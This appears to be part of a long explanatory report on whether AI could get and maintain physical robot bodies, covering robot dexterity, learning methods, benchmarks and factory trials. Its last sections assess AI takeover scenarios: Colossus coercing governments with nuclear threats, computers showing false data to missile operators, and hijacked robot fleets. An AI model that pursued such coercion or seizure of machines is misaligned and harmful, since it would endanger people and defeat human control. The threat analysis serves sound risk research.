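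If a person can do a job through a crude device, a robot's difficulty in doing the same job with that device must lie in the control, not the device. This reasoning covers only jobs that people have done that way. The comparison also makes the prosthetic hook seem slightly more capable than it is, because many of its users have a second, natural hand and can feel the pull of the cable. Binder also grants that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that it was a slow or expensive substitute.

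Brooks's essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had listed the lack of touch and poor finger control among robots' weaknesses and set 15 household challenges for them. Holson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that using a key would require very difficult movements within the hand. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges, including the key, using robots with simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

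His explanation is that a camera close to the fingers can capture visible signs of force. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread squashes, and the network learns to infer pressure from those changes. This weakens Brooks's point about force, at least where the camera is close and something soft gives way. The camera helps less when the robot has to seat a connector deep inside a metal case.

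Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% for a robot attempting a set of challenges. Two tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. It could peel the orange with a metal tool, and the company expects to fix the sleeve problem in its next version of the hardware. For the tasks the robot did learn, people had first operated it by remote control to produce training examples, which showed that the grippers were physically capable of the work.

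Brooks and Binder disagree less about hands than it first appears. Brooks is attacking a business plan in which humanoids take over any manual job without changes to the job. Binder expects machines to get different tools and workplaces. A welding torch or a drill, for example, can be part of the robot's arm, so the robot needs no fingers to hold it or pull a trigger. Binder's version is more relevant to whether an AI could build and maintain bodies, since the AI would have no reason to insist on human methods. But until somebody makes the new tools and rebuilds the workplaces, robots would have to work in buildings that people designed for human fingers, such as data centres where a two-fingered gripper cannot get between the cables.

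### The danger of falling

Brooks also objects to humanoids because of their legs. If a robot's proportions stay the same, its mass grows with the cube of its height. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and Brooks reckons that it needs eight times the energy to keep its balance. At one and a half times the height, the factor is about 3.4. When a walking robot stumbles, its motors drive its legs very quickly to recover, and the legs may badly hurt anybody in the way. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

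When a robot topples over, the energy of the fall is proportional to its mass times its height. Doubling the robot's size multiplies its mass by eight, and so multiplies the energy by 16. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold, so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs, which make it heavier still.

The danger of a robot falling on someone is a serious obstacle to putting humanoids in homes and hospitals, but a minor one for machines that repair machines. Factories already keep many robots behind barriers, and in a building with no people, a fall would endanger only the robot and the equipment around it. A robot with the same arms and hands on a wide, wheeled base would rarely fall, and Holson favours that design.

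### Which repairs need fine touch

Much of the work of building machines requires little sense of touch. Robots can load metal parts into a machine tool, stack battery cells, weld a frame or tighten bolts, as long as a fixture holds everything in a known position. A powered screwdriver can limit its own torque, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist can stop the arm when a part jams. Swapping a whole module, such as a battery that slides out on rails, also requires little touch if the designer planned for it.

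Fine touch matters more when the fingers hide the contact, when the parts are soft or when the right force keeps changing. Examples include plugging in a connector, threading wires through a robot's forearm, seating a rubber seal and feeling for a dropped washer inside a gearbox. The trials with plugs, locks and light bulbs suggest that robots can now do some of this work but still fail too often to do it unsupervised.

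A robot can have touch on this scale without a jointed hand. Robotiq (2026) sells fingertips for its ordinary two-fingered gripper that have 28 pressure-sensing points each and check for tiny slips 1,000 times a second. The company says that custom-built tactile hands often have durability problems. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Brooks. For many repairs, a sturdy gripper with touch sensors may be more useful than a delicate five-fingered hand.

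Repair usually needs more touch than assembly. An assembly line fits identical, undamaged parts, whereas a mechanic may find a bent connector, or a seized bolt that has to be felt to tell whether it is about to turn or snap. An AI could avoid some of this by replacing whole modules instead of mending them, though it would use up its spare parts faster. The difficulty of replacing a robot's elbow motor therefore depends a good deal on how the elbow is designed. A pair of simple grippers could probably replace a sealed motor with four bolts and a self-aligning plug, but almost any robot hand working in 2026 would have difficulty with a motor whose wires run loose through the arm.

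## Teaching machines to use tools

Even with suitable grippers and a well-designed elbow, replacing the motor takes a long series of correct movements, which software has to choose. An AI that could design the motor would not necessarily be able to install it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts like a competent adult, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox* is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Moravec argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent skill that only feels hard.

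### Moravec's paradox in 2026

The paradox no longer holds for running. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). But no robot can yet reliably do a household's laundry from basket to ironing board, as the robotics lecturer Fung points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

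Handling a shirt is harder for a robot than running on a track because the shirt changes shape with every touch, while the track stays the same. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything." The part of the paradox that still holds therefore concerns handling objects, which is also what matters for repairing machines.

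### How a robot learns a task

Engineers still program each movement of many factory robots by hand, but for jobs that vary they now mostly use *imitation learning*. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the person's next command from the camera images at that moment. When the robot works alone, the network predicts a short movement from the current image, the robot carries it out, and the process repeats with a new image.

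Benjie Holson told Scientific American that somebody typically has to demonstrate a task hundreds of times to teach it to a robot. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Understanding AI reports that the trained robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of Holson's household challenges.

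Robots that learn by imitation are known to recover poorly from mistakes. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, the camera shows a view that is rare in the training data, so the network's next prediction is worse and the hand drifts further.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. The software tries movements, receives a higher score when they work, and becomes more likely to repeat the high-scoring ones. It may need millions of attempts, so engineers usually run it in a simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. Simulation suits running and jumping, because the physics of a rigid body on a hard floor is fairly easy to simulate. Cloth, cables and rubber seals are harder to simulate. Some companies also use reinforcement learning on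 real robots. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data.

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the main danger of simulated training the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times explains that the robot, like a blindfolded gymnast, performs its routine impressively until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* gives the example of Unitree's kung-fu robots, which kept their balance through spinning kicks but were replaying recorded human movements without perceiving an opponent. Engineers can add hazards such as kerbs to the simulation, but they have to think of each one first.

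To avoid programming hazards by hand, developers can train a robot in a *world model*, a neural network that has learned from video to generate what a scene would look like after a given action. Wayve and Waymo already train self-driving cars this way. However, world models do badly on situations outside their training data. One trained without examples of seized bolts would have little basis for predicting when a bolt was about to snap.

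### Robot foundation models

Each of these methods can produce a network that does one job. A *robot foundation model* is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers can adapt it to a new job with much less data than they would need to train a new network from scratch.

In 2023, Google researchers built RT-2, an early *vision-language-action model*. They took a language model that could interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it responded to instructions with gripper positions instead of words. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and could issue only one to three commands a second, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Physical Intelligence's first model,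 π0, had 3.3 billion parameters and needed 73 milliseconds to plan a full second of movement. The companies gained speed by using smaller networks, which are worse at planning and handling unfamiliar situations.

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. The model combines a four-billion-parameter language model from Google with a smaller network that generates the motion, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The training data came from many kinds of robot, from people, and from recordings of robots working on their own. Simply merging this data gave poor results, so the company added more context to the instructions that accompanied the training examples.

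The company was looking for an ability to combine old skills into new ones, and *π0.7* (2026) describes trials of this ability on several robots. In one trial, the model folded T-shirts with a type of arm for which it had no laundry data. According to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*, the developers compared the result with that of operators with hundreds of hours of teleoperation experience.

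Google DeepMind followed in July with Gemini Robotics 2, which can control the whole body of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, including its Sharpa hand, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). A companion model handles planning and lets several robots work together. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, stress that such a planner must reason fast enough to keep up with events in the physical world. A smaller version runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it improves substantially on its predecessor, both in simulation and on real robots, but only selected testers have access to it, so few outsiders can check the claim.

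The most informative result for unfamiliar places comes from Figure, which sent humanoids into 30 homes where they had never trained to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version that had not learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The rest of the training was the same, so the difference is good evidence that broad experience carries over to new places. The robots still failed to finish the task in 44% of trials, so they would need a person to supervise them.

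### The shortage of physical data

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but people have left no comparable record of what they do with their hands. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that the world has about 500,000 hours of usable data from real robots, while a general-purpose model would need tens of millions. Collection is slow because a robot can't produce more than 24 hours of experience a day. *Simulation and Human Mocap* gives this limit as the main reason for using simulation. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) attributes robots' not yet benefiting from scale as language models do to the cost of collecting data.

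Companies have found unusual ways to collect more training data for robots. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, which includes a mock convenience store, where people teleoperate robots through chores. In San Francisco, the startup Asimov pays workers to wear sensors on the job and sends sensor-covered cleaners into people's homes, according to Hindustan Times.

The shortage might not last. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 200,000 hours of data daily, exceed the world's current stock within three days and reach 20 million hours in 100 days. But hours are a poor measure of what a robot learns. Asimov cleans a home free the first time and charges for later visits, presumably because a second recording of the same kitchen is worth less. Ten thousand robots moving identical boxes would soon stop recording anything new, and almost none of their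 data would cover rare jobs such as repairing a damaged transformer.

### Language models as robot operators

An alternative is to have a general language model plan the robot's actions, since it has already been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens, tools and machines. Google's SayCan system did this in 2022. Given a request to clean up a spill, the model would list steps such as fetching a rag, and other software would carry them out, which proved harder than the planning.

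Even so, the planners were not very good. Andon Labs, the company behind Claude's vending machine, tested them in October 2025 with a robot so simple that dexterity didn't matter. It had wheels, a camera and a tray, and the language model chose commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo". The robot had to help deliver butter in an office, and the researchers tested five parts of the job separately as well as one complete delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people who had never seen the building averaged 95% when they steered the same robot with the same commands.

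The failures had little to do with handling objects. No model noticed that the person it was meant to visit had moved. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the wrong way while looking at some bags, concluded that it was lost and gave up. Other runs ended when a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots did worse than the ordinary version.

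Anthropic tested a different ability, getting an unfamiliar robot to work. In August 2025, it split eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished, mainly because it connected to the robot's sensors much sooner. The test involved only two teams on one day, so the exact ratio means little.

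In the follow-up, a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening instructions and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude completed four tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the earlier team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it roughly towards home, but people using a handset were better at watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. Anthropic also announced that Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The contrast fits Moravec's observation that abstract reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement.

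Language models struggle to control robots directly partly because they are slow. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model issues one every two and a half to five seconds. They paused their simulator between commands to remove this handicap, but no model got a humanoid up from the floor. With a simulated arm fixed in place, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks, while a specialised robot model scores 86% on the same family of tasks, according to Understanding Robots. Results were far better when the language model supervised a trained robot model, although the pair usually did worse than the robot model alone.

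On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had not designed for robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to an arm that costs about $150 and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds, the picture was good. Jay Chooi of the robot-testing group Robocurve told Understanding Robots about a "huge jump" on a task in which two real arms had to put a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time, and Astra succeeded 95% of the time with no improvement to the hardware.

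Astra struggles with physical control. It fitted a round puzzle piece into a recess in two of 20 attempts, and it lasted five seconds when directly controlling a four-legged robot's walking, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). It briefly topped a benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes this to "book smarts". Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number but struggled to put tubes in a rack.

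One way around the gap is to leave movement to other software. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech gave Astra five ready-made skills, including grasping and opening drawers, and had it control a Unitree humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot threw away spoiled milk and found someone's tablets in a drawer, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. It stood still while Astra was processing, and its finger motors overheated. The researchers have shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen.

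Two tests from late November show how far the newest models have got. In the first, nine models wrote code to operate a simulated Unitree humanoid while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and they moved boxes by squeezing them between the robot's palms. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes.

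The second test, Robots' Last Exam, consisted of 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, warehouses, laboratories and similar workplaces. When the models could move a pair of free-floating grippers anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs. When they had to control the joints of a two-armed robot, no model finished any, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. So a model could plan at least five of the jobs, but the robot's joints and limited reach kept it from finishing them.

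An AI might do better to train a robot than to operate one. Nvidia's ENPIRE system, which researchers described in June 2026, lets coding agents run a robot laboratory. The agents check whether each attempt worked, reset the equipment, read research papers, rewrite the training code and test the result on several real robots at once. They taught robots to install GPUs and cut zip ties, according to *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*. This avoids the speed problem, because the slow language model runs beforehand and a small, fast network controls the robot. It also weakens the argument that an AI without practice at using tools must stay that way, since an AI with access to some robots can organise the practice itself.

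### Factory records

The longest trials of humanoids at real work have been in car factories. During a pilot of about ten months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. According to Volny, the robot did only this job, in a space BMW had prepared for it, while the people nearby moved between tasks and dealt with whatever went wrong. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage.

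BMW has not published how long a person takes to load the same part. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics manager, said the humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Ben Armstrong of MIT said humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

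At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids load and unload parts. City News Service reports a success rate above 98% over more than 60,000 parts and roughly 1,000 hours. If those hours are the total for the group, each robot worked only about 80 hours in a year. A loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily. Fixing this took around 15,000 practice grasps, along with changes to the grip force and the software. Oil on the floor and changing light caused further problems that had not come up in the laboratory.

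According to the same article's forecast, humanoids will need at least eight more years before they can assemble a car's wiring harness. An AI repairing robots would often have to handle wiring.

Folding laundry is messier work than loading metal parts. Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics ran a folding robot at a commercial laundry that needed no human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Physical Intelligence reports that including Weave's data in the model's early training had halved the number of interventions per load, so some of the remaining failures may disappear as more robots go to work and supply more data.

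### Fifty steps in a row

A 98% success rate is high for loading parts. Over 60,000 parts, it allows up to 1,200 failures, or slightly more than one per hour of work, and each failure need affect only one part. In a repair, however, every step depends on the ones before it. If a job has 50 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the chance of finishing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job, but a robot that drops a screw can often pick it up. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds on the first attempt, and *r* the share of failures that the robot notices and corrects. The chance of completing *n* steps is then [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

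| Share of failures put right | 50 steps at 98% | 50 steps at 90% | 500 steps at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A clumsy robot that corrects 90% of its mistakes is more likely to finish a 50-step job than a careful one that corrects none. Better reasoning should also improve a robot's ability to notice a mistake and try something else. When the robot in the Stanford kitchen missed its grasp, it tried another grip or moved its feet, and if that failed it requested a new plan from Astra. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising when a robot's next move was going to fail.

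Some mistakes can't be undone, however. In a separate experiment, the people who ran the November humanoid test gave the nine models a dish and told them it was fragile, and seven broke it at least once. A mechanic can make similar mistakes, such as stripping a thread or cracking a circuit board.

The steps in a real repair also vary in difficulty. If a robot never fails at 49 of 50 steps but succeeds only half the time at the last, inserting a plug, its average success rate per step is 99%. If every step had that success rate, the robot would have a 61% chance of finishing, but its actual chance is 50%. Redesigning the plug so that the robot could always insert it would raise that chance to 100%.

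Measuring a step's success rate well enough to use the formula takes many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. If the robot can't recover from failed steps, it has a 12% chance of completing 50 steps at the top of that range and almost no chance at the bottom. Much of the published evidence on robots comes from 20 trials or fewer.

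Long jobs also require memory. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's models can keep track of what they have done for up to 15 minutes by condensing earlier observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, expects robot companies to concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. That division may work for packing boxes, but it looks less promising for repair work, because a mechanic often learns what is wrong only by taking something apart and then has to change the plan partway through the repair.

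### Brains or bodies

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about when AI could do without people, and part of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software. She expects robots to follow the path of self-driving cars, where she thinks software was the main obstacle. Lee thinks today's robot bodies fall well short of human ones, both in their hands and in how long they last between repairs. He is also wary of extrapolating from software that nearly works. He recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%.

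People who build robot hands tend to agree with Lee. A founder of Kyber Labs, which makes them, told TechFirst that there are "literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work" and that the best ones break all the time. The company benefits if customers see hands as the bottleneck, but its founders also know how often hands break.

Many of the results from 2026 favour Cotra, because the robots improved while their bodies stayed the same. In one of Robocurve's experiments, Astra also stayed the same, but the group gave it better control software, which let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. It then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, according to Laurente-Ticong. The butter robot is further evidence, since people did more than twice as well with the same wheels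 and camera.

These experiments were short, though, and most used jobs that simple grippers can do, so they provide little evidence about Lee's concern with wear. Public records from factories don't resolve it either. City News Service reports that the Kuavo robots' mean time between failures has reached the required standard, but doesn't give the number.

Cotra and Lee have each described what would change their minds. Cotra wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, that would suggest good hands are merely unprofitable so far. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, easily repaired humanoids would persuade Lee, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

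A more direct test would have software and skilled teleoperators use identical robots to replace servers or elbow motors for several months. If the teleoperators could do the work and the software couldn't, the software would be the bottleneck. If both kept failing at the same connector, the robots' hands would be the bottleneck. Lee's case would be strongest if both did well in the first week but most of the robots needed new motors by the end of the second month.

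## Robot uprisings in fiction and the machines that exist

Robots in films rarely need replacement parts. Screenwriters still have to find a way to give them bodies, and some of these ways are more realistic than others.

### How four stories solve the problem of bodies

Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers overthrow the people who made them. Čapek's robots are made of synthetic flesh and have hands, jobs and weapons before they rebel, so they never have to acquire a first body. By the last act, they are wearing out and can't produce successors, because a human character has burned the only recipe for making robots and the rebels have killed everyone who understood it.

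In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with machines from automated factories. A soldier from the future mentions the factories only in passing, and the film doesn't explain who built them, how they survived the war, or where they get metal, chips and electricity. It doesn't address battery life either. In the 1991 sequel, a Terminator says its power cell lasts 120 years, about 700,000 times as long as Agility's Digit 5 should run on one charge. Even Skynet uses human labour. The soldier recalls that the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses.

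The title character of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) begins as a program in the computers of the inventor Tony Stark. The same evening, he walks into a party in a body made from parts of Stark's damaged robots. The film gives him almost everything that the argument about bodies calls for, including a network connection, spare parts and a workshop full of robotic equipment. But he builds the body without any practice, whereas the humanoids at the Chinese bearing factory needed long practice just to hold parts steadily. Later, he takes control of a human scientist's mind and has her build him a better body.

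In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the machine takes power without ever having a body. Colossus is an American computer sealed inside a mountain, with its own nuclear reactor and control of the country's missiles. It joins forces with a Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments disobey, and uses the threat of more to make people install cameras, build it a voice and plan a larger complex on Crete. The film leaves out maintenance: nobody can enter the mountain, yet no pump or circuit inside ever fails. Of the four stories, this one most weakens the argument that an AI without a body is harmless, because Colossus's threats don't depend on robots.

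### Munroe's inventory

In *Robot Apocalypse* (2012), Randall Munroe, who worked on robots at NASA before he drew cartoons, imagines every existing machine attacking people, with new programming but no new technology. He predicts that the revolt would end quickly.

If existing machines revolted, experimental robots would charge at the laboratory door and fall over. The few that could turn a handle would trip on the rubber threshold. Hours later, most of those that escaped would have got no farther than a nearby bathroom, where they would be attacking a paper towel dispenser. Phones could run up credit card bills or vibrate off a table onto someone's toes.

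Cars are a more serious threat, but most of them are parked, and in 2012 few could navigate without a driver. Munroe estimates how many are moving by dividing the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year by an average speed of 30 miles an hour, which gives 100 billion hours of driving. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 11 million cars are on the road at any moment, which he rounds to ten million. They would mainly endanger their own occupants, who could still use the parking brake and a steering wheel mechanically linked to the wheels. Munroe expects many deaths, but not enough to decide the outcome.

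The biggest robots are bolted to factory floors, so people could escape them by stepping out of reach. Military drones come closest to the Terminator, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be shut in hangars when an uprising began.

Munroe makes one exception, for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display, and a computer under hostile control could show them false information. Not everyone would refuse to launch. His only reassurance is that a nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics. Since computers and people tend to be in the same places, machines could not bomb people without also destroying computers. That would deter only machines that wanted to survive. The exception also barely involves robots, since the computers would act through people and through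 missiles that people had already built, much as Colossus does.

A Scientific American essay jokingly recommends shutting the door on any robot that chases you. It reports that in a 2015 contest for disaster-response robots, held by the American defence research agency DARPA, all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a parked car. Less than three years later, Boston Dynamics released a video of a four-legged robot opening a door for another one. Randall Munroe drew a comic the next day, and explain xkcd's *1955*, a reader-written guide to it, notes that the video undercut his earlier reassurance. In the comic's hidden caption, Munroe advises people to worry less about robots than about whoever can afford to build them.

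### The same machines in late 2026

A laboratory robot of 2026 would have a good chance of getting through a door, since humanoids can now do some chores in unfamiliar homes. Robots' other physical abilities have changed unevenly.

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most of these machines still can't leave their place on the floor, so Munroe's verdict on them as attackers holds. He joked that half would attack people by assembling things and half by refusing to. But an AI that needed a body could use robots that assemble things, and 5 million of them on mains power are a large supply of the manipulators it lacks. A hijacker could not remotely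 change the fixtures, grippers and deliveries of parts that fit each robot to its job, so an arm that welds car doors would keep receiving car doors.

Machines that move around are fewer but growing in number. The federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing* puts 2024 sales of professional service robots at more than 199,000. These robots work outside factory production, for instance cleaning floors or carrying goods.

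Robotaxis did not exist as a public service in 2012. In June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled nearly 3,900 of them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That figure gives a rough idea of the size of its fleet, and amounts to one robotaxi for every 2,600 cars in Munroe's estimate of moving traffic. Changes to ordinary cars probably matter more. Many new cars have cameras, can steer and brake by themselves, and receive software over the air, and some have electric parking brakes. A driver in 2026 may therefore have fewer ways to fight back than Munroe assumed.

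Armed drones have changed the most since 2012, when they were mainly large aircraft belonging to a few air forces. Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of small ones. Munroe's objection applies even more strongly to these, because a small electric drone typically flies for about half an hour, and somebody has to load it, charge it and carry it to within range.

Humanoids are the machines that most resemble the ones in films, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide. Another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Manufacturers also disagree about what to count. Unitree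 complains that its rival AgiBot includes robots on wheels, Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) reports. Xataka also gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use, from which it is possible to work out approximate numbers:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
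| Guiding and serving the public | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

So fewer than 4,000 of the 22,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from places such as parks and shops. One Chinese theme park operator expected to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. Many of the humanoids shipped in 2026 are on stages or in laboratories and visitor centres, and Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

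As for Munroe's exception, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise leaves the decision with people, but it doesn't protect them from false information on their screens.

### Waymo and the closed road

The robots in Munroe's inventory mostly fail at simple things, such as doors and thresholds. Waymo's cars are much more capable. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars still have trouble with situations that are rare on the road but obvious to a person.

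When Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that an engineering director at the company also said roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways. Roadworks and police activity had both caused trouble within a year.

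In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed work zones more than a dozen times. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled the cars in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another closed work zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in that incident. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

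Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). The freeway incidents fit that description, and so do others that CBS News lists. Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets and past school buses stopped with their lights flashing, and some shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

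In an uprising, robotaxis would face almost nothing but unusual situations. Police would close roads, traffic lights might go out, and abandoned cars would block junctions. Waymo spent months trying to correct one known weakness without success, which suggests that a hijacked fleet would soon run into problems that nobody had prepared it for.

But driving past barriers and police, which is a fault in a taxi, would not bother a hijacker who wanted to cause harm. The floods and the power cut are better evidence for Munroe, because they can stop a car whatever its instructions are. The Waymo case therefore gives good reason to doubt that hijacked cars could carry out a long and complicated plan, but much less reason to doubt that they could hurt people in the first hour.

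### One software update away

Munroe assumed that the machines would get new instructions but no new abilities. That assumption is harder to defend now that a better language model, such as Astra, can make the same robot arms far more reliable at some tasks. A software update can also reach many machines at once.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises governments. They warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The adversary might be a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI that nobody controls. It would not have to build robots or smuggle them in, because customers would already have bought them and let them into homes, offices and streets. The researchers compare a robot taken over in this way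 to an insider, like an employee who secretly works for someone else.

They think the damage would depend on who controlled the robots. A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault somebody or, at worst, to cause a single mass-casualty event. Organised groups could run a campaign of terror. Only a state, or an AI able to act on the same scale, could direct enough machines to fight something like a war.

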